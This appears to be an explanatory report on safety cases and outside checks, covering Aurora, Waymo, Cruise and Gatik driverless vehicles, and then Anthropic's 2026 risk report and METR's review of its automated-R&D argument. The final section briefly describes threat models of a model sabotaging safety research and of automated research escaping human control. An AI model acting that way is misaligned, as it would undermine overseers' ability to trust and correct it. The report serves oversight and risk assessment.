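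Aurora had completed a case for driving with operators by March 2022. Its "Autonomy Readiness Measure", which tracked progress towards closing the driverless case for Dallas to Houston, stood at 93% in mid-January 2024. A year later, *Aurora Informational Report* (Beuse, 2025) stated that a few claims remained, and in March 2025 the company was still "on the verge" of closing the case. The last 7 points evidently took more than 14 months, so the percentage was a poor guide to how much work was left.

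### Uber's earlier framework

Aurora announced its safety case framework in 2021 as the first to apply to both self-driving trucks and passenger vehicles. It added that no other company "currently operating" in the industry had shared one. That wording excludes Uber, which had already sold its self-driving unit to Aurora.

Uber published its own framework on 16 July 2019, as Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self driving cars* reported. Beuse was Uber's head of safety at the time. The framework's top claim was the same as Aurora's, that the company's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Both companies put cybersecurity under their fourth main claim. Waymo wrote in *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) that it was the first to release a framework for the safety of fully autonomous commercial operations, but its papers describe methods rather than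 a tree of claims.

So Aurora was not the first company to publish a safety case framework. The narrower claim about trucks and cars together is harder to fault, though Uber's top claim was equally general about vehicle type. Shorter versions of the claim are more misleading. *Welcome to Safety Case 101*, for example, calls Aurora's framework "industry-first" without qualification.

Engineers on a system safety mailing list found gaps in Uber's framework within a week. Hunter (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, welcomed its publication but made two criticisms that required no test data. He noted that Uber had left out the strategy and context that should support the goals, and he questioned a goal of using over-the-air updates to shorten the time that vehicles remain open to attack, because an update can itself endanger a vehicle.

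In the same discussion, Jackson (2019) argued that such a framework has little meaning unless the company states the environment it assumes. That objection also applies to Aurora's top claim, since "public roads" could mean an empty Texas highway or a city street in a snowstorm. Aurora answers that each tailored case specifies its own ODD, but people who read only the framework do not see those ODDs.

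### The Driverless Safety Report

Aurora described its ODD in its Driverless Safety Report, which it announced on 25 March 2025 as it prepared to launch in Texas (Aurora, 2025). The company calls the report the fourth edition of its voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA). NHTSA seems to have missed Aurora's earlier editions as well as Waymo's.

The 75-page report follows the framework's five principles but does not list each claim with its evidence. It does include some specific figures. According to the report, the trucks cruise at 65 mph and may reach 75 mph when merging or overtaking. At launch they could drive without an operator in sustained winds of up to 25 mph. Aurora's own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can track objects more than 450 metres away.

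That is about twice the stopping distance of the invented truck, whose safety argument failed in rain with one sensor off. Aurora does not say how far its own truck can see in those conditions, but it explains that the truck cleans dirty sensors, slows down when it cannot see well, and pulls over in severe cases. It also says that its backup systems have "a very small risk" of failing at the same time for the same reason, but gives no figure.

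Aurora looked at fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas to Houston route from 2018 to 2022. It found 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and recreated them in simulation. Aurora reports that its system would have prevented all 29.

This is useful evidence that the system avoids some serious human mistakes, such as inattention. However, Aurora ran the simulations itself. A human driver started each of the 29 crashes, so the simulations cannot show how often the system would cause a crash that a human would have avoided.

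The report was also a poor guide to how the trucks would run on the first day. Aurora listed driving by day and night and in light to medium rain among the things it expected "at launch and as we progress" through 2025. Land Line's *Aurora to put human back in driver's seat*, from a trucking news site, reported that the service began with two trucks that ran only in daylight and could not operate even in light rain. A careful reader would have noticed that Aurora planned to add driverless operation in bad weather later in the year, but the list did not separate what the trucks would do at launch from what they would do later. Aurora was cautious to start with such narrow conditions, and it could have described them more plainly.

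### Launch and the return of the observer

Aurora ran its first truck without a driver on 27 April 2025 and announced the service on 1 May. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora had closed its safety case before launch. The trucks ran between Dallas and Houston with either an observer in the back seat or nobody on board.

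Less than three weeks later, Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive explained that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had asked for the change "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform" (Urmson, 2025). Urmson wrote that safety did not require the change, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. He said Aurora had agreed out of respect for PACCAR, a long-standing partner.

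PACCAR declined to comment to Land Line, so the public has only Aurora's account of PACCAR's reasons. Urmson did not identify the parts. PACCAR may have wanted to be extra cautious about components it had not finished testing, or it may have worried about its liability or reputation. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that the first driverless truck had no logo on the front from Peterbilt, one of PACCAR's brands. Perhaps PACCAR was already distancing itself from the project, but the missing logo is weak evidence of that.

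Accounts of what the observer could do also differed. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle". Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Land Line asked Aurora whether the observer could take control and had a commercial driving licence, but did not get an immediate answer. An Aurora spokesperson later said that observers could sit in any seat because they do not interact with the truck in driverless mode. If so, it is unclear what PACCAR gained by asking for the observer to sit in the driver's seat.

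Aurora tailors its safety case, so the observer's role affects which claims apply. If the observer was a passenger, the driverless case still applied as written. If Aurora or PACCAR relied on the observer to step in, the claims about operators' training and alertness should have come back into scope. The crash in Tempe showed how much can depend on an operator's attention. Urmson does not mention any change to the claims in his post.

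By February 2026 Aurora had 30 trucks, and ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* reported that it planned to introduce new ones without an observer that spring. The new trucks arrived in July. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported that they came from a different manufacturer, International, and that Aurora had closed its safety case for the new truck and hardware before launch. Nobody sits in the front seats, but a member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the back on some trips. Lockridge quotes Aurora as saying this person is not there to drive or supervise.

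FreightWaves cited Morgan Stanley analysts who said in July that PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operating the older trucks without a human observer. The analysts expected PACCAR to approve it eventually, and Volvo to follow when it began its own driverless service in early 2027.

Aurora had reported nearly 440,000 "driverless" miles by the end of June 2026. According to FreightWaves, an observer had ridden in the rest of the driverless fleet since its debut, and Aurora had logged only a little over 6,000 miles when it moved the observer to the front seat. Someone was therefore probably in the driver's seat for almost all of the 440,000 miles. The software may well have done all the driving, as Aurora says, but readers who saw only the total could easily have assumed that nobody was in the cab.

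In October 2026 the federal trucking regulator removed another reason to have someone on board. Drivers who stop on a highway shoulder normally have to place warning triangles around the truck, but an exemption lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. It lasts until 7 October 2031, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*, which also describes the exemption. Later that month Urmson told shareholders that Aurora was hauling freight "with nobody behind the wheel" and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

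### Sharing a safety case without publishing it

The Truck Safety Coalition had opposed the exemption. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* quotes the coalition's complaint that regulators were letting companies experiment on the roads with "such a scarcity of information". Aurora has published much more than most of its competitors, but little of it is test results that an outsider could check.

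Beuse and Lieu wrote in 2023 that every company building autonomous vehicle technology "should openly share their safety case". They also opposed any law that would require one, because they expected companies to treat it as a "check-the-box exercise" and to care more about compliance than about finding problems. This worry is reasonable if officials only confirm that a document exists, but less convincing if they read the argument and can reject it, as they do for British offshore platforms.

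Aurora has shared its claims and general approach and let outside firms examine parts of its work, but it has not published a closed safety case. Beuse and Lieu proposed a practical compromise in the form of a report that goes through the claims and puts the main evidence in context, so readers don't have to search through thousands of documents. The Driverless Safety Report partly does this. For G3.1, it would need to add some indicators with their trigger levels and readings.

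A reader concerned about PACCAR's prototype parts could search Aurora's published framework for a claim that covers unfinished parts in the base vehicle. If there were no such claim, the reader could ask Aurora about the possible gap. Even if there were one, the published material would not show which parts were involved, how they had performed in tests, or whether the Safety Review Board had accepted a risk that PACCAR would not.

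## Audits, crash reports and investigations as checks on published claims

The public cannot find out which risks Aurora's Safety Review Board has accepted, but some outsiders can learn more. An auditor can read unpublished evidence if the company allows it. Researchers can count crashes because a federal order requires companies to report them. Investigators can demand records, usually after something has gone wrong.

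### What UL 4600 asks of an assessor

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may be a company employee. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was the standard's lead technical contributor, explained in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and a reader can trace its claims to evidence. The development team makes the detailed technical judgements in a separate self-assessment.

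For the hypothetical truck, an assessor would check that the claim about sensor range is supported by a measurement. A good assessor would also ask why all the measurements came from dry days. But the engineers, who had overlooked the rain, would be the ones to judge whether the range was sufficient.

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Koopman encouraged companies to hire an outside firm to assess their safety cases, but companies do not have to publish anything. The assessor's report covers how well the case conforms to the standard, not what the case contains. Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". UL revised the standard's text on external and independent assessment in the 2022 edition, so some of these details may have changed.

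Conformity is also limited evidence of safety. The 2023 edition calls its own requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

### The audits that companies have announced

Waymo, Aurora and Gatik, which runs driverless delivery trucks, have announced outside reviews. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, carried out most of them. Several of the reviews used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

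| Company and date | Auditor and subject | Yardstick | Who paid, according to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2024 | TÜV SÜD: safety management system | AVSC guidance on safety management | Not stated |
| Waymo, December 2024 | TÜV SÜD: programme for first responders | Industry best practices | Not stated |
| Gatik, April 2025 | TÜV SÜD: approach to the safety case and functional safety | TÜV SÜD's own framework | Gatik engaged TÜV SÜD |
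| Waymo, November 2025 | TÜV SÜD: process for managing the safety case | AVSC guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases | Not stated |
| Waymo, November 2025 | TÜV SÜD: remote assistance | AVSC guidance on remote assistance | Not stated |
| Aurora, 2026 | Edge Case: safety case | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and NHTSA's safety elements | Aurora retained Edge Case |

The announcements about safety cases give favourable conclusions without the auditor's full report or a list of the problems found. Companies normally pay their own auditors, and shareholders rely on the audited accounts. But a listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion, whereas a driverless-truck developer can keep a bad review private.

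Waymo (2025) wrote that TÜV SÜD read its policies, interviewed staff and checked that they applied the policies consistently. This partly answers the concern that only Waymo employees review Waymo's safety case, since an outsider can check, for instance, whether staff fill in the column for counter-arguments. However, TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages the case, and Waymo does not claim that the auditors judged its targets strict enough. The industry also wrote much of the criteria that auditors use. When Waymo (2024) announced the review of its first responder programme, Francesca Favarò, its head of safety best practices, said the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". This is useful work for an experienced company, but it means that auditors are partly testing Waymo against ideas it helped to develop.

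Aurora announced in 2024 that the auditor TÜV SÜD had interviewed Aurora's chief executive, among others, and had praised the company for making its safety team independent. The audit covered how Aurora makes decisions, so it could not show whether its trucks stop in time.

The 2026 audit came closer to answering that question. Edge Case spent three months reviewing the structure of Aurora's whole safety case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It concluded that the claims were "backed by hard facts", but did not disclose how many it sampled or whether any fell short.

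A larger sample makes an auditor less likely to miss weak claims. Suppose a safety case has 460 claims, the total Beuse gave for Aurora in 2024, and ten of them have weak evidence. An auditor who picks 50 claims at random has about a 31% chance of missing all ten. With 150 claims, the chance falls to about 2%. An auditor can do better than random sampling by choosing the claims most likely to be weak, and Edge Case may have done so.

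Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he does not select projects or influence reports. The arrangement is still awkward because he helps oversee the company that audited his own. The audit also came nearly a year after Aurora's first driverless run, so it could not have been a check on the decision to launch.

In October 2024, Gatik announced that an outside assessment of more than 700 "safety portfolios" had to be "completed and closed" before it ran driverless trucks at scale. TÜV SÜD was to confirm that the safety case fully conformed to its requirements, including UL 4600. Edge Case, then called Edge Case Research, was to help with development and safety engineering, so a different firm would assess Gatik's work.

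In April 2025, Gatik (2025) announced that it had "successfully closed" two major pillars of the assessment and that TÜV SÜD had provided "independent, third-party validation". Gatik then replaced the press release with a corrected version, which described the review as a "preliminary assessment" of its approach and a "progress checkpoint" on the way to future compliance with standards (Gatik, 2025). An excerpt at the top of the corrected version still contained the phrase "independently-validated audit". Six days after the original release date, Gatik published an update, *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), under the heading "Flawless Progress Report".

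Gatik (2026) announced that it had been running driverless trucks since mid-2025, after an independent review of "critical components" of its assessment framework. That review was narrower than what Gatik had promised in October 2024. Gatik may have completed more of the assessment than it announced, but it did not report that TÜV SÜD had confirmed conformity with UL 4600. Readers could notice the change only because the promise was so specific.

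### What the crash-reporting order requires

Companies have much less choice about reporting crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes on public roads. The order applies if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The deadline depends on severity:

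- **Within five days:** any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing.
- **By the 15th of the next month:** less severe crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, and some cheaper ones, such as those in which the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved.

The previous version had no minimum for property damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a crash that a company no longer has to report, in which another driver hits an automated vehicle and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence. Safety researchers probably don't need most of these reports, but comparisons of crash totals from before and after June 2025 have to account for the change.

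A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA withholds the information while its chief counsel considers the request. A reader might learn that a car hit a cyclist in the rain, but not whether the company had designed it to drive in rain or how the company explained the crash.

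NHTSA publishes the reports largely as companies submit them. Its page on the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies must update a report when they receive new information but do not have to seek it out. They also do not have to report fleet size or mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report can reach $27,874 per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

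The order covers only crashes. It does not require a company to report that its driverless car blocked an ambulance or passed a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

### Who can check a crash-rate study

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. It also lets readers download a list of its crashes with NHTSA's report numbers, so they can look up each one in the federal data. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver and about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than its human benchmark.

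Waymo wrote the federal reports too, so finding the same crash in both places does not independently confirm its account. A serious crash would still be hard to hide, because the other people involved, the police and insurers would know about it. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check, and most of it comes from Waymo's own logs. An error in the mileage would have to be large to change the conclusion. If Waymo had reported an 85% lower crash rate than human drivers and had overstated its mileage by 10%, the true reduction would be 83.5%.

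The choice of human benchmark can make a larger difference. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind. Its contributors included staff from Waymo, Cruise and the trucking company Torc, as well as university and insurance researchers. It cites estimates that more than half of human drivers' crashes involving injury or property damage, including about a third of those involving injury, are never reported to police. A company that reports almost every scrape would therefore look worse than it should in a comparison with police records. Researchers can estimate the missing human crashes, but the result depends on their estimate. One alternative is to compare only events that both sides record reliably, such as airbag deployments.

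Scanlon and colleagues also recommend that researchers cite every data source, describe the vehicles and where they drove, quantify uncertainty, and document each step so that someone with the same data could repeat the calculation. None of the fifteen recommendations requires publishing the underlying data, so a study could follow the checklist even if only the company could repeat the analysis.

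A 2023 study by Waymo researchers found 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks, according to slides by Victor, a Waymo safety researcher. The study covered 7.14 million miles, with 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.78 for human drivers. The injury result is uncertain because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 20 expected from the human benchmark. A standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 56% to 97%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo still looked considerably safer, and it has since driven many more miles, which narrows the range.

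Gatik's January 2026 announcement provides much weaker evidence. The company reported 60,000 driverless orders completed "without incident", but only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads. At the 2023 study's human rate of 4.85 police-reported crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver would cover 10,000 miles without such a crash about 95% of the time. That rate is for cars, not delivery trucks, but 10,000 miles would still be too few with a somewhat different benchmark.

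Scanlon and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system will avoid severe crashes because it avoids minor ones, since the two may have different causes. Cruise had a failure of this kind.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, published a safety report in November 2022 that described how it managed safety. In April 2023 it claimed that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in similar conditions, and 92% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor. That summer it bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers".

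On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured but survived.

NHTSA suggests moving out of traffic as one of the post-crash steps in a VSSA. A company could have written that its cars pull over after a collision, and both NHTSA and the public would probably have been reassured. A reader would have spotted the danger only by asking how the car knew that nobody was underneath it.

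Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials the next day. According to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, staff tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what had happened. Internet problems sometimes interrupted the video, and staff did not say that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew. California's DMV said that it had not seen that part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order. The law firm criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not conclude that they had set out to deceive regulators.

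The consequences followed over the next year:

- **October 2023:** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.
- **November 2023:** Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.
- **June 2024:** The California Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty.
- **September 2024:** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept additional reporting requirements.
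- **November 2024:** Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, very little for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

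No one could have predicted this failure from Cruise's crash statistics. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its April comparison covered only a million miles. Even after the event, the statistics would not capture it well. A human driver caused the initial collision, so Cruise might not count as the primary contributor, and dragging someone does not add a second collision to the total.

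Cruise discovered the failure from its own recordings within hours, and regulators depended on the company to tell them. Cruise did not give a full account despite the reporting order, but the order gave NHTSA a legal basis to punish the omission.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

School officials, rather than crash data, revealed how often Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing while children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses, and by late November it had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year.

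Waymo updated its software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The district said that some of the 19 cases had happened after Waymo told it about earlier fixes, and it later reported more cases. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Waymo's readiness criterion on traffic laws covered this hazard in general terms. But because Waymo does not publish its minimum scores, an outsider cannot tell what went wrong. Waymo's tests may have missed the situations the cars encountered in Austin, or the cars may have failed tests by a margin Waymo considered tolerable.

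TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme would not necessarily have caught the problem either, because staff can follow a sound procedure consistently and still release software that drives past stopped school buses. Waymo announced the audit in the same month that Austin's officials reported their count.

Waymo has found and fixed some other faults much faster. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo began updating its software nine days later and announced a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 vehicles that might hit gates, chains and similar barriers, about six months after releasing a fix. By the time of that recall, NHTSA had been investigating for a year.

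More recently, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026. The hazard was already known, since NHTSA has said since 2017 that a VSSA should cover work zones.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

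If both figures are right, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at the higher speed, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. That is a considerable benefit. Waymo uses the same comparison in its collision avoidance tests.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough on its approach, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison does not test this, because the model driver starts at the same speed as the car.

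NHTSA's question matters because small differences in that speed can change the outcome. Under constant braking, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds depends only on how hard the car brakes and over what distance. The square root of 17² − 6² is about 15.9, so a car that began braking equally hard at the same point, but at just under 16 mph, would have stopped before it reached the child. This calculation is rough, since the child was moving and a slower car would have arrived later, and it does not show that 17 mph was reckless.

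Waymo's published method covers caution on the approach as well as braking, but Waymo has not published what speed it considers careful enough beside a school at drop-off. Everyone knew about the collision at once, so the dispute is about how to judge the failure rather than how to detect it.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police officers and other first responders, according to a law firm's account published by Mondaq (2026). NHTSA had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, traffic cones and flashing lights. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system performs badly even though nothing has broken.

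NHTSA did not name any companies or set a performance standard. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings that it planned to schedule by the end of July, and warned that it could use its enforcement powers. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

The hazard was already known. NHTSA had asked companies to consider emergency vehicles in their self-assessments since 2017, and San Francisco's fire department was recording incidents with driverless cars in 2023. Waymo had obtained an outside review of its first-responder programme in 2024. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes Waymo's statement that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests and that these confirmed the car could recognise officers' instructions and "handle active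 accident scenes".

The letter does not show that this review was wrong, because NHTSA may have had other companies in mind for some or all of the incidents. But a closed-course test can only include scenes its organisers think to stage. A real fire may have hoses across the road, smoke over the cameras and an officer too busy to signal clearly. Firefighters and police officers were well placed to notice these failures, most of which the crash-reporting order would not have captured.

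Representative Kevin Mullin responded with a bill that would require an emergency hotline with a 30-second response time. The bill would also let officials order driverless vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. These requirements would be much easier to check than a company's general statement that it works closely with first responders. NHTSA is separately planning tests of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, which Morrison hopes to finalise before the end of President Trump's term.

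In a letter in March, months before NHTSA's warning, the truckers' association OOIDA asked for oversight that did not rest on "unverified assurances from industry" (quoted in Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026).

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that a safety case is supposed to involve finding and fixing faults in service. Nat Beuse argued in 2020, while still at Uber, that a robust safety case is a continuing process rather than an award for passing a test. Waymo likewise uses data from the road to check its original assessment, as Future Transport-News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* explains. No test programme will anticipate everything, and one software update can correct a mistake across a whole fleet, whereas human drivers cannot learn from one another's crashes in that way.

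A recall does not always prove that a safety case was worthless. In the case of the towed pickup, Waymo found a rare problem and quickly began to correct it. Too much stigma around recalls might also make companies slower to announce them.

But a company that relies on monitoring has to notice its failures and fix them. In Austin, a school district used cameras to document Waymo cars repeatedly passing its buses, and the cars kept doing so after Waymo said it had made changes. Cruise noticed its failure immediately but withheld the most important fact from the people who could have stopped its cars. A developer that makes this argument also needs to accept that other people on the road bear the risk while it learns, and that most of them never agreed to.

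Waymo could let outsiders judge its monitoring by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered, and how many they passed illegally, before and after each update. Austin's cameras recorded the illegal passes, but they could not show how often cars across Waymo's fleet had stopped correctly.

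## How frontier AI developers' risk reports work and what reviewers found

Most of the driverless-car failures described above happened on public streets, where a school bus camera or a firefighter could record them. A frontier AI developer's failures may happen on its own computers, so outsiders depend more on what the company writes about itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two company-wide risk reports in 2026. It let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, publish reviews of parts of both reports.

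### Risk reports, system cards and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy about what a developer will do as its models become more capable. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out capability thresholds and the safeguards each should have. One threshold is AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally.

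A system card describes a single model. Anthropic publishes one with each release, mainly to report how the model performed on tests of potentially dangerous capabilities.

A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic has to combine the test results with evidence about its safeguards and state how much risk remains. It plans to publish a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models.

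The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, gives the model's scores on research tasks. Anthropic's framework sets the capability level at which the company recommends stronger safeguards. In the risk report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks and describe tests of individual models in system cards or model cards. A company can publish both kinds of document without saying how much risk it thinks its models pose.

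### The four threats in the February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the current version of its policy. It considered four threats:

| Threat | What Anthropic worries about | Rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, for example by altering the results of safety research. | Very low but not negligible |
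| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI does most research itself, and progress becomes fast enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control. | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | An individual or small group with few resources uses AI to obtain one. | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A better-resourced group uses AI to create something far more destructive than COVID-19. | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

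The summary gives no probabilities for these labels, so two readers could agree that a risk is "very low" while assuming quite different probabilities.

For each threat, Anthropic describes the danger, the models concerned, their capabilities and the safeguards around them, then rates both the marginal and the absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk already posed by other developers. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company that considered only marginal risk could excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor already sold one just as dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy, its board and a separate trust must explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on that argument.

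Some of the ratings depend mostly on what the models cannot do, and others on safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic could no longer rely on its best models being too weak to help. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The ratio was about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model, so it used the result from Opus 4.

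Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The safeguards include classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic also vets users who are exempt from the filters, pays people to find ways around the filters, and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. To accept the rating, a reader has to believe that these safeguards worked and that Anthropic had switched them on.

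### The argument that AI could not yet automate research

For automated R&D, Anthropic relied almost entirely on what Opus 4.6 could not do. Its argument has three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research, and is not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development.
3. If a model cannot fully automate research in any of these fields, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

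Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence for the first step.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | How much it helps the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from a public software engineering test | It solved about 21 on average. | Some, because the model still failed more than half. |
| An internal set of tasks in improving machine-learning code | It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. | Very little, because the tasks have become too easy to reveal a limit. |
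| A second internal set, based on small research projects | It scored 0.613. Anthropic could rule out parity with an entry-level researcher only below 0.6. | None, because the model passed the cut-off. |
| A survey of 16 technical staff | According to Anthropic, none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. | The main support. |
| Tracking the pace of progress across models | Progress had been fairly steady for about a year. | Some, but Anthropic had low confidence in the estimate. |

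Anthropic acknowledged that the limits of Opus 4.6 were getting harder to demonstrate with concrete evaluations, so its argument relied mostly on the opinions of 16 employees. Asking them was reasonable because they know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and lacked the context to decide what mattered most. But their median estimate of the productivity gain from using the model was 100%, which would mean getting twice as much done.

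Anthropic also worded the first step in two ways. In its summary, it called the model "far from" fully automating research, but in the detailed argument it wrote that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. A model that was moderately close would fit only the second description.

### METR's review of the argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating.

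METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results from tracking the pace of progress. METR also used material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It still did not see everything; for example, Anthropic gave it only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

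The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents would have picked that answer whether they thought the chance was 40% or 1%. A 40% chance would be hard to reconcile with a rating of "very low", so the survey could not distinguish a reassuring result from an alarming one.

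Five of the 16 respondents did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. It would not have contacted anyone who chose "unlikely" after misreading the question, so the corrections could only make the risk look lower.

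METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced respondents. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about whether respondents could judge the model's effect on their work at all, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates.

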